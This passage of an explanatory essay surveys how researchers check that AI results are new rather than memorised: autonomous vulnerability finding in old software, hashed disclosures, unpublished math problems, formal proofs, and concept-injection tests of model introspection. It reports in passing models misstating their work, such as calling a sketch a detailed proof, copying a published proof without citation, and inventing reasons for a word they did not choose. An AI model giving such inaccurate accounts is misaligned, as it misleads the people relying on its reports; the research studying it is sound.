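| The problem and its answer | An unpublished question from a mathematician's own research | Related theorems and methods | Expert referees |
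| Only the answer | A flaw in old software, or a proof of an old conjecture | The code or the conjecture, and failed attempts | A program that detects the error or checks the proof |
| Only the model's present state | A pattern that researchers add while the model is running | People's descriptions of their own thoughts | The researchers' record of what they added |

The difficulty with this kind of test is confirming that the answer was unavailable when the model was trained. The proposal to train a model on text from before 1911 has a different difficulty, because the answer is now in every physics library and has to be kept out of the training data.

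### Unknown flaws in old software

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes tests of an Anthropic model's ability to find security flaws. Most of the researchers' existing tests had become too easy for the model, and when they gave it known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. They therefore asked it to look for flaws that nobody knew about. They argue that if it found one, it could not have recalled the flaw from its training data.

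Researchers gave the model a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection, and asked it to find a flaw. They ran many copies and pointed each at a different file so that the copies would be less likely to find the same flaws. One copy found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The code had been public all that time and was probably in the training data, but a report of the flaw should not have been.

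They mostly looked for a type of flaw that a separate program can confirm. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 112 flaws in the Firefox browser this way, and all of them were genuine. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. The number of runs doesn't weaken the case for novelty, because finding a flaw by luck still counts as finding it, but it does make one success weak evidence of how often a single run would work.

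The argument is sound if the flaw really was unknown, but an intelligence agency or a criminal group may have discovered it years ago and kept quiet. This hardly matters for memorisation, since a model can't memorise a secret that never reached its training data. The exception is private text that developers do train on. Anthropic lists chats among the data sources for Claude Opus 5, for example, so a programmer who once described a flaw to a chatbot could in principle have put it into a later model's training data.

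A more serious possibility is that the flaw had been reported earlier and nobody noticed. Someone may have described it on a mailing list that the current maintainers never read, or quietly fixed it in another version of the same program. The maintainers' surprise shows only that they didn't know about it. A careful tester would search old bug reports, discussions and related versions of the code before calling any one flaw new. But earlier reports are unlikely to explain the results as a whole, because Carlini and colleagues describe thousands of serious findings.

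A 27-year-old flaw, unlike a recent news event, may also have near-duplicates in the training data. Programmers copy code, so the same mistake can turn up in several programs, and someone may have reported it in only one of them.

Even if the model has never seen a copy of the answer, it has learned from many past reports what kinds of mistake to look for. Carlini and colleagues accept this, describing the specific flaws as novel but the techniques for exploiting them as well understood. They add that most human experts also reuse known types of flaw. The test shows that the model can apply what it has learned to a case nobody had written about.

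### Fixing the date of a finding with a hash

Researchers who find a serious flaw can't publish it until the software's maintainers have fixed it. In the meantime, outsiders can't check the claim, and someone else may publish the same flaw first. Carlini and colleagues dealt with this by publishing hashes of their unreleased documents.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. They used a version of SHA-3 that produces 224 bits, written as 56 hexadecimal digits. If *d* is the document and *H* the function, the procedure is:

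1. Compute *h* = *H*(*d*) and publish *h* today.
2. Publish *d* later, once it is safe to do so.
3. Anyone can then compute *H*(*d*) and compare it with the old *h*.

Publishing the hash does not reveal the document, because nobody can feasibly recover the document from it. The publisher also cannot feasibly prepare two documents with the same hash and choose between them later, since this would take about 2¹¹² attempts by the best general method. If the released document's hash matches the published one, the document therefore existed in exactly this form when the hash appeared.

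The hash proves very little until the document comes out. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind their hashes could be empty. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

A hash also sets only the latest possible date for a finding. It can show that Anthropic had a document by April 2026, and so did not copy it from a report that appeared in June, but it can't rule out an earlier report of the flaw from 2015, as a novelty test must. An author can show that a document is no older than a certain day by including something unpredictable from that day, such as a winning lottery number or a public random string.

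If the hidden document contains only a short answer, such as "yes" or "no", anyone can hash each possible answer and see which one matches. Adding a long secret string to the document before hashing it prevents this.

### Research problems with unpublished answers

*First Proof*, a project run by mathematicians (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), uses new problems that have no public solutions. In February 2026, the mathematicians released ten questions from their own research. They already had proofs of about five pages or less, which they had never put online or presented in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later.

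This test depends more on secrecy than on dates. Some of the proofs may be older than a model's cutoff, but if nobody published them before the test, their age doesn't matter, and neither does an error of several months in the cutoff. A leak could ruin the test, and the most likely source is the testing itself. When the mathematicians tried out questions on commercial models, they turned off the option that lets companies train on the conversations, but they note that Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for thirty.

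Even so, material related to at least two of the questions was already public. A short sketch of the proof for Martin Hairer's question had been on his homepage for some time, and GPT-5.2 Pro quoted it, wrongly describing it as a detailed proof. Joe Kileel's question was a variant of a theorem he had published with two colleagues in 2024. The best answer was essentially correct and used a different argument from Kileel's. It came from a run in which the prompt told the model not to search the web, so any help from the 2024 paper probably came from memory.

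The best model answer to Tammy Kolda's question was correct and more efficient than her own, because it used an idea she had not thought of. She then searched for the idea and found it in a 2016 paper. An expert's surprise is therefore weak evidence that an idea is new, even when the expert wrote the question.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, made the procedure stricter. The organisers themselves ran four AI systems on ten new problems, with one attempt each and no human help. Before that, the people who wrote the problems had tried them on several models under agreements that the companies would keep no data. These trials also served as a search for earlier answers, and the organisers dropped two candidates because a model's response led them to a published result that more or less settled the question.

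At least two expert referees graded each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced it. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. On three problems, some systems used arguments that differed from the human ones, and one solution to a problem about random processes impressed the referees with its new approach.

Problem 2 shows that a correct answer to a new question can depend heavily on old text. Its author, Richard Schwartz, had already published a solution to an analogous problem, and three systems solved the new one by adapting that proof. Several solutions followed Schwartz's paper almost line by line, including the labels in the argument, without citing it. The systems could download papers during the test, so the borrowed passages may have come from retrieval as well as memory.

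Results from the third batch came out in October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, leaving aside faults in citation and writing. The best system, ProofCouncil, which combines several models, solved nine. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, at a total cost of $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, solved none. Memorised answers can't explain these scores unless several unpublished proofs had leaked.

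According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees now score attribution separately from correctness. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. A missing citation makes it hard for a reader to tell which steps are new and which the model took from earlier work.

### A famous problem and a list of obscure ones

Old problems, such as the invariant subspace problem, allow a similar test if nobody has solved them. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation has an eigenvector, a direction that it only stretches or rotates. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that the line in that direction is an invariant subspace, because the transformation maps it into itself. Hilbert spaces extend the ordinary notions of length and angle to infinitely many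 dimensions. The open question was whether every bounded linear operator on a complex, separable Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself.

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample, found by an unreleased Claude model, which shows that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how the auditors rebuilt the Lean version from its source files and ran it through three separate proof checkers, all of which accepted it.

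The auditors also checked that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had published counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles may not be defined. A model that restated one of those in new notation would have produced a correct proof of a known result. For Hilbert spaces, two preprints from 2023 had claimed the opposite, that an invariant subspace always exists. A model that repeated the literature would therefore have called the problem open or given the wrong answer.

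A proof checker can establish that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. The evidence that this proof is new is that specialists had worked on the problem for decades, and an earlier correct solution would have been major news. Few problems receive that much attention, and a published solution to an obscure one can go unnoticed.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that solved the problems.

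Since then, AI systems have solved Erdős problems themselves. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an AI agent resolved nine of 353 problems listed as open, for a few hundred dollars each, with proofs checked in Lean. The formal check removes doubts about errors in the reasoning but does not answer the question Bloom raised, so each result still needs a search for earlier solutions.

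That search takes a lot of work when many results arrive at once. In October 2026, OpenAI released preprints on 372 open problems. It described 63% of the problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. At that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs. Only ten proofs came with their prompts, so outsiders could not check the model's input for the rest.

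### New results from memorised parts

A result can be new even if it uses only known ideas. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an example from August 2026. A staff member had asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, then still open. The hypothesis states that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros do. The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

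The model obtained the 67.2% bound by combining a recent series of papers by four mathematicians with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. It may well have memorised the substance of both, but no earlier text contained the bound because nobody had combined them in this way. The date argument therefore applies to the finished result, while each step needs to be traced separately.

The model's subagents, copies of it working on separate parts of the task, downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already made the discovery. This check was sensible but not independent, since the same model could overlook the same paper twice. Anthropic also asked two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, to examine the work. Goldston co-authored the recent papers that the result builds on, so he was well placed to recognise an earlier version.

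Such a combination is more impressive when the connection was harder to see. To test this, a tester could give the same source papers to a weaker model and ask what follows from them. If the weaker model also finds the new result, most of the difficulty was in picking the right papers.

Some discoveries rely less on existing results, so there may be few borrowed steps to trace. In July 2026, a Claude model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a polynomial map can be reversed by another polynomial map. According to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, the counterexample is remarkably simple, and the hard part seems to have been finding it among an enormous number of possible maps.

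### Reports on the model's own state

Training text cannot record what happens inside a model during a conversation after its release. A question about the model's present state therefore has an answer that did not exist at training time, even if the wording of the question is years old. The model's answer is hard to check independently because researchers usually don't know the right answer.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this by creating the state. The method, which first appeared in 2025, is called concept injection. It uses a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes at each of its layers while it processes text. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words:

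*v*(dust) = *a*(dust) − average of *a*(other words).

In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, then asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. During some trials, a program added a multiple of *v* to the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × *v*.

The prompt did not mention the chosen word. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought, named the right concept, wrote coherently, and reported the thought before using the word. The last condition matters because an injected pattern also makes the model more likely to write about the concept, and the model could otherwise work out the answer from its own output.

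Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and one of the best injection strengths. Lindsey found these settings by trying many, so the figure may slightly overstate how often the model succeeds. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never reported one. At low strengths it usually detected nothing, and at high strengths its answers became confused or garbled.

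Memory can't explain the successes. The training text contains countless descriptions of people noticing their own thoughts, so a model can easily learn to write such a description. But it could not have learned from them which word the researcher would choose, or whether a given trial would have an injection at all. (Newer models may have trained on Lindsey's paper, including its word lists, so a fresh test should use new words and keep the trials without an injection.)

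The injection might instead make the model more likely to answer yes to any question, so Lindsey repeated it with unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The number of yes answers did not rise. The model might also claim to notice a thought because this lets it write about the injected word. In another version, the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept if it noticed nothing, so it could write about the word without a false claim. The success rate was 18% in 50 trials, about the same as before.

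The result was much weaker when Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, which is a vaguer question. Injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but the model seemed to recognise the injected concept in only two of the 50 answers. Counting only the yes answers would have greatly overestimated how often the model recognised the concept.

A related experiment shows that a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong. Lindsey inserted a random word into Opus 4.1's response, as if the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the activations before that word, the model more often said the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. Injecting the concept after the word did not have this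 effect. The model's answer about its intent therefore depended on its earlier activations, which is evidence of some access to them, even though its claim to have intended the word was false.

### Noticing a disturbance and identifying it

Lindsey's definition of success requires a model both to notice that something has changed and to identify the concept, and these abilities may have little to do with each other. Adding a pattern for "dust" makes a model more likely to write "dust" whether or not it has access to its own state. Lindsey therefore finds it unsurprising that the model names the right concept once it has reported a thought. The initial report is harder to explain, because the pattern for "dust" has no obvious connection with the idea of an injection.

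The experiments with random patterns also suggest that a model can detect an injected pattern without being able to identify it. At a high injection strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought in nine of 100 trials. The words it offered had no discernible link to the patterns, and Lindsey suspects that it made them up. A fairly simple process could produce this result, such as a check for activations that are unusual in the context.

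Research on models with downloadable weights supports the distinction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments by Lederman and Mahowald in which models could detect that something was abnormal but often invented the concept. Lederman and Mahowald also considered whether a model might infer the disturbance from the text it is reading, which an injection can make seem improbable, rather than observe its own activations.

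Replications also show that results depend heavily on the prompt. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested whether injections make a model more likely to answer yes specifically to questions about injected thoughts, a bias that Lindsey's unrelated questions could not reveal. The results varied greatly with the wording, but some evidence of introspection remained after these controls. The researchers have since changed their interpretation of one of the controls, which suggests that such results are hard to interpret.

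In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding background information about introspection to the prompt cut Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% but helped Qwen-32B. The study also measured how well the results distinguished between nine concepts, and the highest score was 1.66 bits of information. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the models were well above chance but far from reliable.

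A better test would score detecting an injection separately from naming the injected concept. One prompt in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tells the model that half the trials will include an injection and asks it to answer 1 for no or 2 for yes, then to name the concept if it chose yes. If half the trials do include an injection, guessing would be right 50% of the time on the first question. The chance of guessing the concept is much lower and depends on how many words the researchers could have used.

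### What a correct report shows about experience

The test confirms only part of a correct report. When Opus 4.1 detected an injected pattern for text in capital letters, it linked the pattern to loudness or shouting, which the researchers could check against their record of the injection. It also described the pattern as "overly intense", but the experiment could not confirm this. In other trials it claimed to have an emotional response. The training text contains many descriptions of feelings, so these details could easily be memorised phrases attached to a new and correct observation.

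A system can also report its state correctly without experiencing anything. A thermostat responds to its own temperature, but few people would conclude that it feels warm. Lindsey requires more than this, including an internal representation of the state as a state, but did not show directly that the models have one. The results could arguably count as evidence of access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report. They do not directly address phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like to be in a state. Some theories hold that a system must represent its own states to be conscious, while others hold that a biological body is what matters. Lindsey therefore advises against drawing strong conclusions about AI consciousness from these experiments.
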